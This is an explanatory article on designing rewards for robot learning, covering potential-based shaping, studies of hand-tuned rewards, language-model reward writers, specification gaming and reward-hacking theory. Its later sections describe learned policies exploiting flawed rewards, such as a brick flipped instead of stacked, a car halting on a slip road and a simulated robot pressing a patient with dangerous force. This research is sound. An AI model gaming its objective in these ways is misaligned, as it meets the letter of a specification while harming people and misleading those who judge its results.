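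Participants still preferred goals. In the main study, 87% found goals easier, and participants took an average of 82 seconds to write a goal, compared with 149 for a reward. In a separate test, 15 other people picked the video that matched a given goal or reward, and they chose correctly more than 90% of the time for both. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The samples were small, and each task had only six or seven facts and no element of chance.

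Checking temporal-logic rules seems much harder. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann asked 62 people whether sets of STL rules would keep a player safe and let it complete its task in a simulated game of capture the flag. On average, participants were right 45% of the time. They were better at recognising valid rules than at spotting faulty ones, and those who knew formal methods tended to be overconfident. A manager's approval of a formula is therefore weak evidence that it matches what she meant. Showing her simulated runs that satisfy the formula, including some bad ones, would probably be a better check.

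### What a threshold leaves open

Limits and rules replace weights with thresholds, which operators of industrial plants often have already. But every threshold needs a sensor, and somebody has to decide where to set it:

| Rule | What has to measure it | What people have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Touch someone on at most 1 trip in 100,000 | Force sensors all round the robot | How light a touch counts as contact |
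| Always stay 0.5 m from people | A camera or laser scanner that detects everyone | Whether 0.5 m is enough for a frightened patient |
| Eventually reach the door | An estimate of the robot's position | How late is too late |

Rules can also conflict in ways the people who wrote them didn't foresee. If two visitors stand talking with 1.4 m between them, a robot 0.6 m wide can pass between them with at most 0.4 m on each side. Under the rule, it must wait until they move, even if it is carrying an urgent blood sample. The hospital could allow 0.4 m for urgent deliveries, but it would have to decide how much delay justifies coming 10 cm closer, the same trade-off it would make when choosing a weight.

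## Making the reward learnable: shaping, trial and error, and language models

An untrained delivery robot seldom reaches the laboratory door by chance, so designers add shaping rewards along the way. They then train the robot, watch what it does and change the reward formula. In recent years they have also used language models for parts of this work. These methods can speed up learning, but they can also change what the robot learns.

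### Rewarding progress

Suppose the designer adds +1 for every metre the robot moves towards the door and nothing for moving away. A delivery at 1 m/s now earns 60 for progress plus the original 9.40, or 69.40. But a robot that shuttles back and forth for the full 600 seconds covers 300 m towards the door and 300 m away. It collects 300 points, loses 6 for time and ends with 294 without delivering anything.

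The obvious fix is to subtract a point for every metre travelled in the wrong direction. Ng, Harada and Russell found the general rule behind this fix in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Researchers were already using shaping on physical tasks. For example, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998).

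The rule lets the designer choose any function Φ (phi), called a potential, that assigns a number to each state of the machine and its surroundings. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. For the delivery robot, γ is 1 and Φ could be its distance from the start of the corridor in metres. Over a run of n steps, the extra rewards add up to

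[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

In this telescoping sum, every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The robot's total shaping reward therefore depends only on where it starts and stops, no matter how often it moves back and forth. With discounting, the sum telescopes in the same way, to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

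The stopping place can still cause trouble, because runs that end at different points collect different totals. The designer can prevent this by setting Φ to 0 whenever a run ends, whether at the door or at the time limit. Shaping then adds the same amount, −Φ(s₀), to every run from a given start, so it can't change which policy is best. The table compares the returns:

| Run | No shaping | +1 per metre towards the door | Potential | Potential, set to 0 at the end |
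|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers in 60 s | 9.40 | 69.40 | 69.40 | 9.40 |
| Shuttles for 600 s, ends at the start | −6 | 294 | −6 | −6 |
| Never sets off | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Touches someone, then waits 1 m from the door | −56 | 3 | 3 | −56 |

Without the correction at the end, the robot would earn a higher return by bumping into someone and stopping just short of the door than by staying where it was. The correction makes the returns match the unshaped ones exactly. The extra reward still arrives at every step, which helps algorithms that learn from individual steps, such as those with a critic.

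Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, any other addition may make a worse policy score highest unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced some well-known faults in shaped rewards to additions that lack this form, and gave methods for constructing potentials from distances and subgoals. For the hospital robot, a subgoal potential might be 5 while it is carrying a sample and 0 otherwise, so it would lose the 5 points if it put the sample down again. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extended the theorem to the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

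The guarantee covers which policy is best, but not how quickly the robot finds it. If Φ measured straight-line distance through walls, it could draw the robot into a dead end for much of its training. The formula also has to use the same γ as the learner, or it has the same discounting problem as HPRS.

### Walking with fewer terms

Designers of walking robots rarely use only potentials. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) reports that rewards for humanoids have often had more than 20 terms, for things such as posture, joint angles and foot placement. Such rewards are hard to tune, because even three possible weights for each of 20 terms give about 3.5 billion combinations.

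Seo and colleagues used fewer than ten terms and added one only when they needed it:

| Term | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Match the commanded speed and rate of turning | The task itself |
| Follow a target height for the feet | Guides the swing of the leg |
| Stay near a default pose | Avoids extreme joint positions |
| Keep the feet parallel and uncrossed | Keeps the legs out of each other's way |
| Earn points for every step without a fall | Keeps the robot on its feet |
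| Keep the torso upright | Stability |
| Avoid abrupt changes in the commands to the joints | Smooth movement |

A run ended if any part of the robot except its feet touched the ground. The penalties started small and grew as the robot stayed up longer, much as Knox and colleagues suggested for crash penalties. Training took 15 minutes on one graphics processor, which simulated thousands of robots at once. The team ran trained policies on two real humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1.

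Only the first term measures the task. The others partly guide learning and partly express a preference about how a robot should walk, and the formula doesn't separate the two. For instance, a penalty for leaving the default pose still applies after the robot has learned to walk, so it continues to affect which gait earns the most reward. The designers may want that effect, but if they don't, Ng and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule it out.

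It is also hard to tell how much the short reward contributed, because Seo and colleagues randomised friction, mass and terrain, pushed the simulated robots and used mirrored copies of the training data as well. Their experiments compare learning algorithms but don't compare short rewards with long ones.

A recording of a person can replace many of these terms. Seo and colleagues trained the G1 to dance for more than two minutes, lift a box and push an object by rewarding it for staying close to recorded human motion, using a reward from an earlier system called BeyondMimic. The recording shows where the feet go and how the torso leans, so the designer doesn't have to describe either. But every new movement needs a new recording. Similarity to the recording is also only a proxy for completing the task, so if the reward tracks only the body, a robot can copy a lifting movement closely without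 lifting the box.

#### A reward the robot can compute for itself

The usual first term, matching a commanded speed, has a practical problem: a real humanoid has no sensor that measures its speed directly. Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *STRIDE*, therefore built a reward from the robot's motion sensor, which measures acceleration. In the main term, a is the measured acceleration and g the acceleration the robot should have at that moment, both smoothed over time:

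r = a(2g − a) / 0.75²

The 0.75 is the robot's highest target acceleration, in m/s². If g is 0.5, the robot gets a reward of 0.44 for accelerating at exactly 0.5, and nothing for standing still or accelerating at 1.0. Accelerating backwards at 0.5 gives a reward of −1.33, so rocking back and forth doesn't help.

A robot walking at a steady speed has no acceleration, so another term rewards it for holding the commanded speed. The robot estimates its speed by adding up its accelerations. The remaining terms penalise falls, turning, leaning, an unusual upper-body pose and jerky commands.

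In simulation, the G1 and the T1 learned to walk after 12 to 14 minutes of practice by a single robot. They fell about 440 times while learning, compared with more than 2,000 times without the team's two other changes, stiffer joint control and mirrored training data. Even 440 falls would be hard on a real machine. The simulated sensor also had no error. If a real one read 0.05 m/s² too high, the speed estimate would be off by 0.5 m/s after ten seconds, an error as large as the commanded speed. Bohlinger and Peters expect such errors to build up and had not yet tested the method on hardware.

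### Trial and error by hand

Most designers choose a reward's terms and weights by trial and error. In a survey of 24 reinforcement learning experts, 92% had designed their most recent reward this way (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*).

To see how this affects rewards, the team simulated an animal living on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The animal can eat only when it isn't thirsty, has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, and is hungry again as soon as it stops eating. The task metric is how many of 200 steps it spends not hungry. The designer must assign a reward to each of four conditions: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

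#### Rewards that suit one learner

Booth and colleagues trained a simple algorithm on 5,196 different rewards, ten times each, and ranked the rewards by the task metric. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate, which sets how strongly each experience changes the policy, and ranked them again. The rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

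One reward gave −1 to every condition except being neither hungry nor thirsty, which got 0.1. In 1,000 further trainings, the animal averaged about 6 steps without hunger per run with a discount factor of 0.99, and about 47 with 0.8. Comparisons between four algorithms across 107 rewards showed similarly weak agreement, from −0.08 to 0.25. A designer who tunes a reward with one algorithm therefore can't assume that it will work with another. Tests that compare algorithms on a single reward may also favour whichever algorithm the designer tuned it for.

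#### What 30 people wrote

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people from four American research universities to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings within an hour. They counted as experts if they had done research with reinforcement learning or passed a thorough course in it. Seventeen were doctoral students and seven were undergraduates.

| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Tried at least two rewards | 93% |
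| Added shaping | 97% |
| Wrote a reward that worked when food and water were in adjacent corners | 83% |
| Wrote a reward that failed when they were in opposite corners | 53% |
| Overfitted the reward | 68% (15 of 22) |

The shaping was unnecessary, since every available algorithm could learn from a plain reward for not being hungry. The 53% are the rewards that failed to encode the task. Even a perfect learner would have behaved wrongly under them in the hardest layout, so better training can't fix them.

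The 68% figure is less certain. It covers the 22 people who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward each person had tried, using three standard algorithms. They counted a case as overfitting if an earlier reward beat the submitted one by 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 runs, which is only four steps per run. They also left out the participant's own algorithm and settings, so some of these rewards may simply have been bad choices. In other cases the difference was large. With one of the algorithms, a reward that one person abandoned averaged about 28 steps without hunger per run, while the one they submitted averaged 0.2.

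#### Judging moments instead of totals

The participants explained their thinking aloud as they worked. Most (83%) rated how good each condition was and used the ratings as rewards. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for both. The learner maximises the sum of these rewards over time, so they can encourage the wrong behaviour even though they seem to rank the conditions reasonably.

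An animal that stays at the water and drinks earns up to 0.3 a step, or 60 over a run. If the food is nine steps away, the animal has a 61% chance of becoming thirsty before it gets there (1 − 0.9⁹), and then loses a point for every step back to the water. The best policy under this reward is to keep drinking and never eat. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards add up over a run.

The delivery robot's designer could easily do the same. Being near the laboratory is better than being far from it, so she might give 0.5 points for every second the robot spends close to the door. A robot that reached this area after 60 seconds and waited there until the time limit would earn 264 points after a 6-point time penalty, compared with about 10 for delivering promptly.

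The study used one small grid, and many of its participants were students. An experienced engineer would probably do better on a familiar machine. But the participants had an undisputed task metric and only four numbers to choose. Booth and colleagues recommend keeping one fixed reward that defines the task and a second that designers can adjust to suit the learner. Designers can then test every adjustment against the fixed reward.

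### Language models that write rewards

Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, automated this loop. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and writes a batch of reward programs.
2. The system trains a policy with each of them.
3. It keeps the reward whose policy scores best on the task.
4. The language model receives the score, with statistics on how each term changed during training, and writes an improved batch.

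Rewards in the same batch can vary in quality. In one run of Eureka with eight rewards for pressing a button with a robot arm, the best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never succeeded.

The language model's first reward can also lower performance. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested generated rewards mainly on grid puzzles. On an easy puzzle, where the program has to get past lava, average success fell from 64% without shaping to 38% with the model's first reward, though results varied widely between training runs. The most common faults were misinterpreting the simulator's data and "reward flooding", in which the program collects repeated bonuses instead of finishing the task. Wang and colleagues point out that generated rewards rarely have the potential form, so they aren't guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

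Their system trains briefly, looks for warning signs and asks the language model for a correction. One sign is a high average reward with a success rate below 20%, which would immediately catch the shuttling delivery robot. In a harder puzzle with a key and a door, the success rate rose from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6%. But much of the gain may have come from warning the model about typical faults. When the first request included the same warnings, later revisions no longer had a reliable advantage in any of six comparisons.

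#### The humanoid that threw the package

Eureka's revisions relied on numbers, and very different behaviour can produce the same numbers. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), a simulated humanoid was supposed to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. With Eureka's reward, the humanoid threw the package there. Because the package reached the target, a success rate could not show that the humanoid had not followed the instructions.

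The Reward Design Agent adds video to the reward-writing loop. A vision-language model splits the instruction into subtasks, watches recordings of each trained policy, and scores every subtask from 0 to 1 with a written explanation. The explanations go into the next round of reward writing, but the model doesn't supply the reward itself.

In one round, the humanoid pushed the box by leaning its torso on it. The model scored the subtask "place both hands on the rear face of the box" at 0.5 and labeled the contact weak. It then added a term equal to the smaller of the two hands' contact values, and multiplied the reward for moving the box forward by that term. If the left hand scores 0.8 and the right hand 0, the average is 0.4 but the smaller value is 0, so pushing with one hand earns no reward for moving the box forward.

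Lee and colleagues compared this system with Eureka and with the rewards that people had written for each benchmark. Alignment is a rating from 0 to 1 of how well a video matches the instruction:

| Reward | 12 tabletop tasks: alignment | Success | 4 humanoid tasks: alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
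| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

On the package task, the humanoid soon delivered the package every time, but its alignment score started at 0.30 and took several more rounds to reach 0.68. If the search had stopped at the first complete success, it would have kept the robot that leaned on the box.

The alignment ratings came from another language model, GPT-4.1, which also worked from video. It may therefore miss the same things as GPT-5, the model that guided the search. The system also had trouble when subtasks competed. In a basketball task, rewards for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from throwing it.

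*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) used a similar approach to make robots move in a particular style. It describes a four-legged robot that was supposed to trot but could earn a high reward by pulling itself along with its front legs and dragging its hind ones. The system stores every reward it has tried, with notes on the resulting videos, so it can return to an earlier attempt when a change makes things worse. Human raters preferred its results in 51% to 63% of comparisons. The team also ran one trotting policy on a real Unitree Go2.

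Their results show that video ratings can miss large differences between methods. For trotting, the video model gave an older method called Language2Reward 4.61 out of 5, almost the same as ROOT's 4.67. But on a measure computed from the simulator that combined staying upright, keeping to the right speed, foot contacts and smoothness, Language2Reward scored 9.8% and ROOT scored 86.8%.

### Comparing the methods

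Until recently, each team tested its method with its own models, tasks and training budget. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and the AI company Anthropic, put six published methods and two new ones into a common framework called BIRD. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards.

| Method | How it searches | How it chooses between rewards |
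|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Revises the best reward of each batch | Benchmark |
| REvolve | Changes and combines rewards in several separate groups | Benchmark |
| RF-Agent | Explores a branching tree of earlier rewards | Benchmark |
| R\* | Swaps terms between rewards and retunes their numbers | Benchmark |
| CARD | Writes one reward at a time and screens it against stored runs | Keeps revising one reward |
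| Reward Design Agent | Revises subtasks and rewards after watching videos | Video rating |
| ERA-U (new) | Adds five changes to the Reward Design Agent | Video rating |
| ERA-S (new) | Same as ERA-U | Benchmark |

"Benchmark" here means the success check or the hand-written reward that comes with a task. The language model never saw the code of the hand-written reward. Every search trained 40 policies, in five rounds of eight rewards, except CARD's, which trained only four. The 21 simulated tasks included moving objects with an arm, running and hopping, caring for a patient, and walking and crawling as a humanoid.

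REvolve did best overall among the published methods, and only the Reward Design Agent beat it on the humanoid tasks. The others performed similarly, although some use a much more complicated search than Eureka does.

#### Thirty design choices

The team then switched 30 design choices on one at a time, in up to three of the methods and on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the policy that earned the most from its own reward during training, instead of the last version
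- summarising the feedback for the language model
- using success at the task as the score
- letting the language model see the last four turns of the exchange

The other 26 had small or uncertain effects. They included putting advice on reward design in the prompt, giving the model the simulator's source code, and showing it how each reward term had behaved. Some may still help in particular settings, since the effects differed between tasks.

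To build ERA-U, the researchers tried 24 variants of the Reward Design Agent on four tasks and stopped when one was clearly better. ERA-S and ERA-U ranked first and second across all 21 tasks, and kept those ranks when the researchers excluded the tasks used during development. This suggests that systematically testing simple changes can achieve more than elaborate search methods.

Later rounds brought smaller gains, probably because the language model mostly adjusted weights and seldom changed the structure of a reward. The researchers also measured how far each reward was from the benchmark's hand-written one, using a distance that ignores potential-based shaping. Over five rounds on the arm tasks, the rewards moved significantly closer in 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and further away in 10. The policies improved anyway, so a better score doesn't mean the search has recovered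 the hand-written reward.

#### Scores and human judgement

To find out whether high scores meant good behaviour, two of the paper's authors rated 257 video clips for completion (did the robot do the task?) and most of the clips also for naturalness (did it do the task as the rater expected?). They weren't shown which method had produced each clip, but they knew the purpose of the study.

Their agreement, measured by how similarly they ranked the same clips, was 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness, where 1 is the same order. These figures come from only 24 and 17 shared clips. The match between human completion ratings and benchmark scores depended heavily on the kind of task:

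| Tasks | Match between people and score | Average score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Running, hopping and similar | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Care | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Humanoid | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

People judged the care tasks more generously than the benchmark did. They saw a robot arm reach the patient and hold a plausible position, but often couldn't tell whether the tool was touching the right spot. The match between people and the benchmark on these tasks is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.76.

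Raters were harsher on the humanoid tasks because the benchmark gave credit for upright forward movement that they didn't regard as walking. Nine of 67 learned humanoid policies earned more than three-quarters of the available reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers then programmed a humanoid by hand to hop backwards or rock in place, and it scored about as well, so the fault lay in the benchmark's human-written reward.

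The most worrying policy controlled a robot meant to scratch a simulated patient's itch. The policy scored at least 75% on the benchmark's reward, but at one point the robot pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 N, over ten times the 300 N impact limit that ISO/TS 15066 sets for the upper arm. It scored low on a separate measure of the patient's preferences, which the search didn't use.

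Two raters are too few to establish what people in general find natural. The finding that a policy can combine a high score with dangerous force doesn't depend on the number of raters, because the simulator recorded the force. All the tests took place in simulation, and the researchers used only one language model, so other models might produce better or worse rewards.

The team also compared its video model's completion ratings with the benchmark scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model was off by an average of about 0.42 for the highest-scoring policies, while people were off by about 0.23. A search guided by video may therefore not reliably distinguish a good policy from a very good one. The researchers recommend giving the model quantities it can't get from the video, such as speed when the task is about speed.

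For the delivery robot, that would mean sending the peak force on the front shell and the distance to the nearest person along with each video. The hospital could also set fixed limits on these two measurements that the language model isn't allowed to edit, and let it revise only the shaping. If the shaping has the potential form, a poor choice of Φ can slow the robot's learning, but it can't make shuttling earn more reward than delivering.

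## Checking the reward for loopholes

A reward can look sensible and still be highest for behaviour that nobody wants. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the title term as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had collected about 60 examples at DeepMind. The learning algorithm is working correctly in these cases, so Knox and colleagues object to terms such as "reward hacking", which imply that the learner is at fault for a mistake in the reward. A weak algorithm may never find the loophole, so a reward that has caused no trouble for years can fail when somebody installs a stronger algorithm.

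### Where loopholes come from

Sometimes the reward leaves out an outcome that matters, as with the simulated robot that pressed dangerously hard while scratching a patient's itch. The fix is to measure that outcome and add it to the reward.

In other cases the reward covers the attribute, but only through a proxy that the policy can satisfy without achieving the attribute itself. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. The reward was the height of the red brick's bottom face while the arm wasn't touching it. The arm flipped the brick over, which raised the bottom face without any stacking. A better reward would also require the top face to be above the bottom one, and the bottom face to line up with the blue brick. People can easily forget one of these conditions because they imagine them all together when they picture a stacked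 brick.

The fault can also lie in the simulator. One simulated robot meant to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. That trick would probably fail at once under real friction, so engineers can catch some of these loopholes by running the policy in a second simulator. But Krakovna and colleagues warn that real systems rest on false assumptions too. For example, a program that directs traffic could exploit a bug in the routing software.

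### How rarely a simpler reward is safe

Every practical reward simplifies what people want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when such a simplification is safe to optimise. They call two rewards hackable if some pair of policies, π and π′, comes out in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ is a policy's expected return under the true reward, and J₂ is its expected return under the simplified one. If no such pair exists, raising one return can never lower the other.

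Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If it either cleans a room or doesn't, some simplifications are safe:

| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Simplified reward | Safe? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | Yes | The kitchen is worth no more than either of the other rooms |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | No | The attic alone earns more than the bedroom and kitchen together |
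| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Two rooms are always worth more than one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | No | The attic and bedroom earn more than the kitchen, but are worth less |

Even the safe simplified rewards stop being safe once the robot can act at random. In the first row, for example, one policy might clean only the attic, on half of all days, while another cleans the attic on 40% of days and the kitchen every day. The simplified reward scores the first policy higher (0.5 against 0.4), but the second has the higher true value (1.4 against 0.5).

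Skalse and colleagues prove that if the learner may choose any policy, including random ones, a simplified reward is safe only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy and so can't rank them. This holds even if the learner considers only policies that already score well. If it chooses from a finite list of policies, however, there is always a safe reward that isn't equivalent to the true one. A hospital that picks from three tested policies is therefore in a better position than one that lets an algorithm search among all possible policies.

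Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict. It counts a reward as hackable even if training would never encounter the pair of policies that proves it, so it can show that hacking is possible but not how likely it is. They recommend using a learned reward to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then testing that policy before anyone uses it.

### Stronger learners and sudden failures

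In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied how likely reward hacking is in practice. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks and trained learners of different strengths on them.

In the traffic task, the learner controlled a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers, either where a slip road joins a motorway or where a road narrows from four lanes to one. It observed the positions and speeds of its cars and their neighbours, and set its cars' acceleration. The goal was to keep journeys short and acceleration low. One of the flawed rewards replaced journey time with average speed.

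Suppose 19 cars are on a motorway at 25 m/s, and all of them slow to 20 m/s when another car joins. The average speed of the 20 cars is then 20 m/s. If the joining car stops on the slip road instead, the average is higher, at (19 × 25 + 0) / 20 = 23.75 m/s, although that car's passenger never arrives. In the experiment, small neural networks learned to merge, while large ones learned to stop.

In the insulin task, the learner chose a dose every five minutes for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, using the previous four hours of glucose readings and doses. The reward measured the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but the true objective was the expected cost of treatment, counting $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. Preventing one visit therefore saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. Larger networks reduced the risk further but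 used so much insulin that treatment cost more.

| Task | Flaw in the reward | Did the true result get worse with larger networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of journey time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |
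| Insulin | Health risk instead of cost | Yes, without a sudden shift |

The other four flawed rewards were for pandemic restrictions and a video game, and one of them also led to a sudden drop. Pan and colleagues varied the size of the networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. They found similar effects with other kinds of capability. For example, when they let the cars choose their acceleration more precisely, the flawed reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell.

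The insulin result depends on what counts as the true objective. Pan and colleagues took the view of a patient who has to choose the cheapest treatment. Someone who could afford the insulin might well prefer the larger network's doses.

Most of the flawed rewards were strongly correlated with the true one, even after training, so a high correlation did not show that a reward was sound. Pan and colleagues also tested automatic detectors meant to tell good policies from bad ones by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector was right less than 60% of the time on at least one task, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

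#### Has anyone confirmed the sudden shifts?

Later work supports part of this. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reused the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks. In each, the flawed reward rose and fell with the true one during ordinary behaviour, but this correlation broke down when a learner optimised the flawed reward.

They based their definition of hacking on this pattern. It starts from a base policy, which for the hospital could be the robot's existing controller. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward while that controller is driving the robot, and hacking occurs if a policy trained on the proxy does worse on the true reward than the controller did. This definition fits how designers work better than Skalse and colleagues' does, since designers usually picture normal behaviour when they write a reward.

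It also suggests a remedy, subtracting a penalty from the reward when the new policy strays too far from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues found that comparing the situations the two policies reach works better than comparing only their actions. A small change in steering can look harmless and still take the robot somewhere the base policy never took it. In all their tasks, the policies trained this way did better on the true reward than the base policy.

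These experiments compare penalties, so they don't test whether failures start suddenly as networks grow. Nobody appears to have reproduced the sudden shifts on a physical robot or in a working plant. The evidence is still a handful of simulations with deliberately faulty rewards. It is enough to justify repeating the checks whenever a team installs a larger network, a better sensor or a faster controller, because passing them with the old part is weak evidence that the new one will pass.

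### Eight checks

Knox and colleagues' checks need little more than a calculator and some recorded or imagined runs. A reward that fails any of the first five is faulty, and failing any of the last three is a warning. The final column adds what each check would miss.

| Check | What to compute or look up | What failure looks like | What it can't catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Which terms measure outcomes and which give advice on how to behave | Advice without a guarantee that it leaves the best policy unchanged | Wrong weights on the outcomes |
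| 2. Order of preference | The returns of two runs that everybody would rank the same way | The worse run earns more | Pairs of runs that nobody thought of |
| 3. Tolerance of risk | The success rate at which a gamble and a safe default earn the same | A rate that people would find reckless | Risks outside the chosen gamble |
| 4. Loopholes | The returns of a run with odd behaviour and of the same run without it | The odd run earns more | Loopholes that training hasn't found yet |
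| 5. Missing attributes | The list of outcomes that matter, compared with the terms | An outcome has no term | Outcomes that nobody listed |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Which terms change after a single event | The same harm counts twice | Whether the total penalty is right |
| 7. Trial and error | The reason for every past change to the reward | Somebody changed the task to suit the learner | A bad reward written in one attempt |
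| 8. Incomplete description | The reward, the conditions that end a run, the discount factor and the length of a time step | One of them isn't written down | A bad reward with complete documentation |

The delivery robot's original reward fails the second check because it gives 9.40 to a fast run past a patient who has to press herself against the wall, and only 8.80 to a slow run that leaves her undisturbed. The reward also fails the third check, because its indifference point is 0.692.

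For the fourth check, suppose the trained robot passes so close to a bed that the patient pulls in his arm, and it arrives after 58 seconds. The designer edits the run so that the robot keeps its distance and arrives after 60 seconds. The original run has a return of 9.42 and the edited run 9.40, so the close pass earns 0.02 points more. Knox and colleagues note that small loopholes like this are harder to spot than a robot going round in circles, because the robot still completes the task.

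The eighth check concerns the length of a time step, which can change the task. If a programmer applies the penalty of 0.01 to each step instead of each second, and the controller takes ten steps a second, the penalty for a minute of driving is 6 points instead of 0.6. The advantage of driving fast also grows from 0.6 to 6 points, so driving fast scores higher than driving slowly and never touching anyone, even if the fast robot touches someone on one trip in nine.

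None of the eight checks tests whether the sensors are accurate, so a reward can pass all of them even if the force sensor misses every contact at the robot's side.

#### What the checks found in driving research

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten closely, largely by corresponding with their authors. Most of the rewards they could test failed each of the first three checks, and on some checks all of them failed.

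Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used shaping, and two more arguably did. Their rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, steer straight or avoid changing lanes. These behaviours are usually good, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the 13 were among the ten papers examined closely, and none of the eight separated its shaping from its true reward or offered any guarantee that the shaping was safe. Only one discussed the harm, reporting that its reward for keeping to the middle of the track stopped a racing car from taking the fastest line.

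The second and third checks produced the earlier results on crashing and staying parked. In the fourth, Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes. They suspect that designers had already noticed and patched these during training, leaving the subtle ones. They also found that all ten rewards lacked at least one attribute, though they call this comparison highly subjective.

All eight research teams that described their design process tuned the reward by trial and error. Knox and colleagues accept this when designers are adjusting a separate shaping reward, or when designers have changed their view of what good driving is after watching the car. Only one of the ten papers published its reward, discount factor, time step and ending conditions in full.

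The survey is several years old and covers one field, so it can't be used to estimate a failure rate for current rewards. Its most useful finding is probably that a few minutes of arithmetic could reveal a lot about work that had passed peer review.

### Comparing rewards without training a policy

The usual way to test a reward is to train a policy and watch it. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains why this can mislead. The policy may behave badly because the algorithm failed to learn from a good reward, or it may behave well under a bad reward until conditions change. Suppose a robot should deliver a sample to the laboratory or, if that is closed, to the nurses' desk, and should never leave it in the corridor. If the reward ranks the corridor above the desk, the robot will deliver every sample correctly until the first evening the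 laboratory is closed, then leave one in the corridor.

#### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Gleave and colleagues' method, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), compares two formulas directly. It first removes any potential-based shaping, by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where s and s′ are the situations before and after action a, and the capital letters stand for situations and actions drawn at random. Take γ = 1 and a potential equal to the distance travelled. Moving from 10 m to 11 m adds 1 point of shaping. But random moves from 11 m earn on average 1 point less shaping than random moves from 10 m, so the first two averages cancel the bonus. The last one removes any constant.

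EPIC then measures the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of steps, and converts it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, a correlation of 0.98 gives 0.1, and a correlation of −1 gives 1. Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change the distance.

A small distance D limits how much true return the hospital can lose by training on the wrong reward, even in a building with a different layout. The limit is 16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ), where ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward for one step and K is larger when the steps that good policies take are rarer in the sample. The limit can be very loose. With 60 positions, two actions and an evenly spread sample, K can be as high as 60² × 2 = 7,200. At γ = 0.99, the limit is then about 11.5 million × ‖R‖ × D. In Gleave and colleagues' experiments, the distance was still a useful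 predictor of how well training would go.

Two rewards can lead to the same behaviour even when the distance between them is large. This fits the BIRD experiments, in which policies improved even though their rewards came no closer to the hand-written one.

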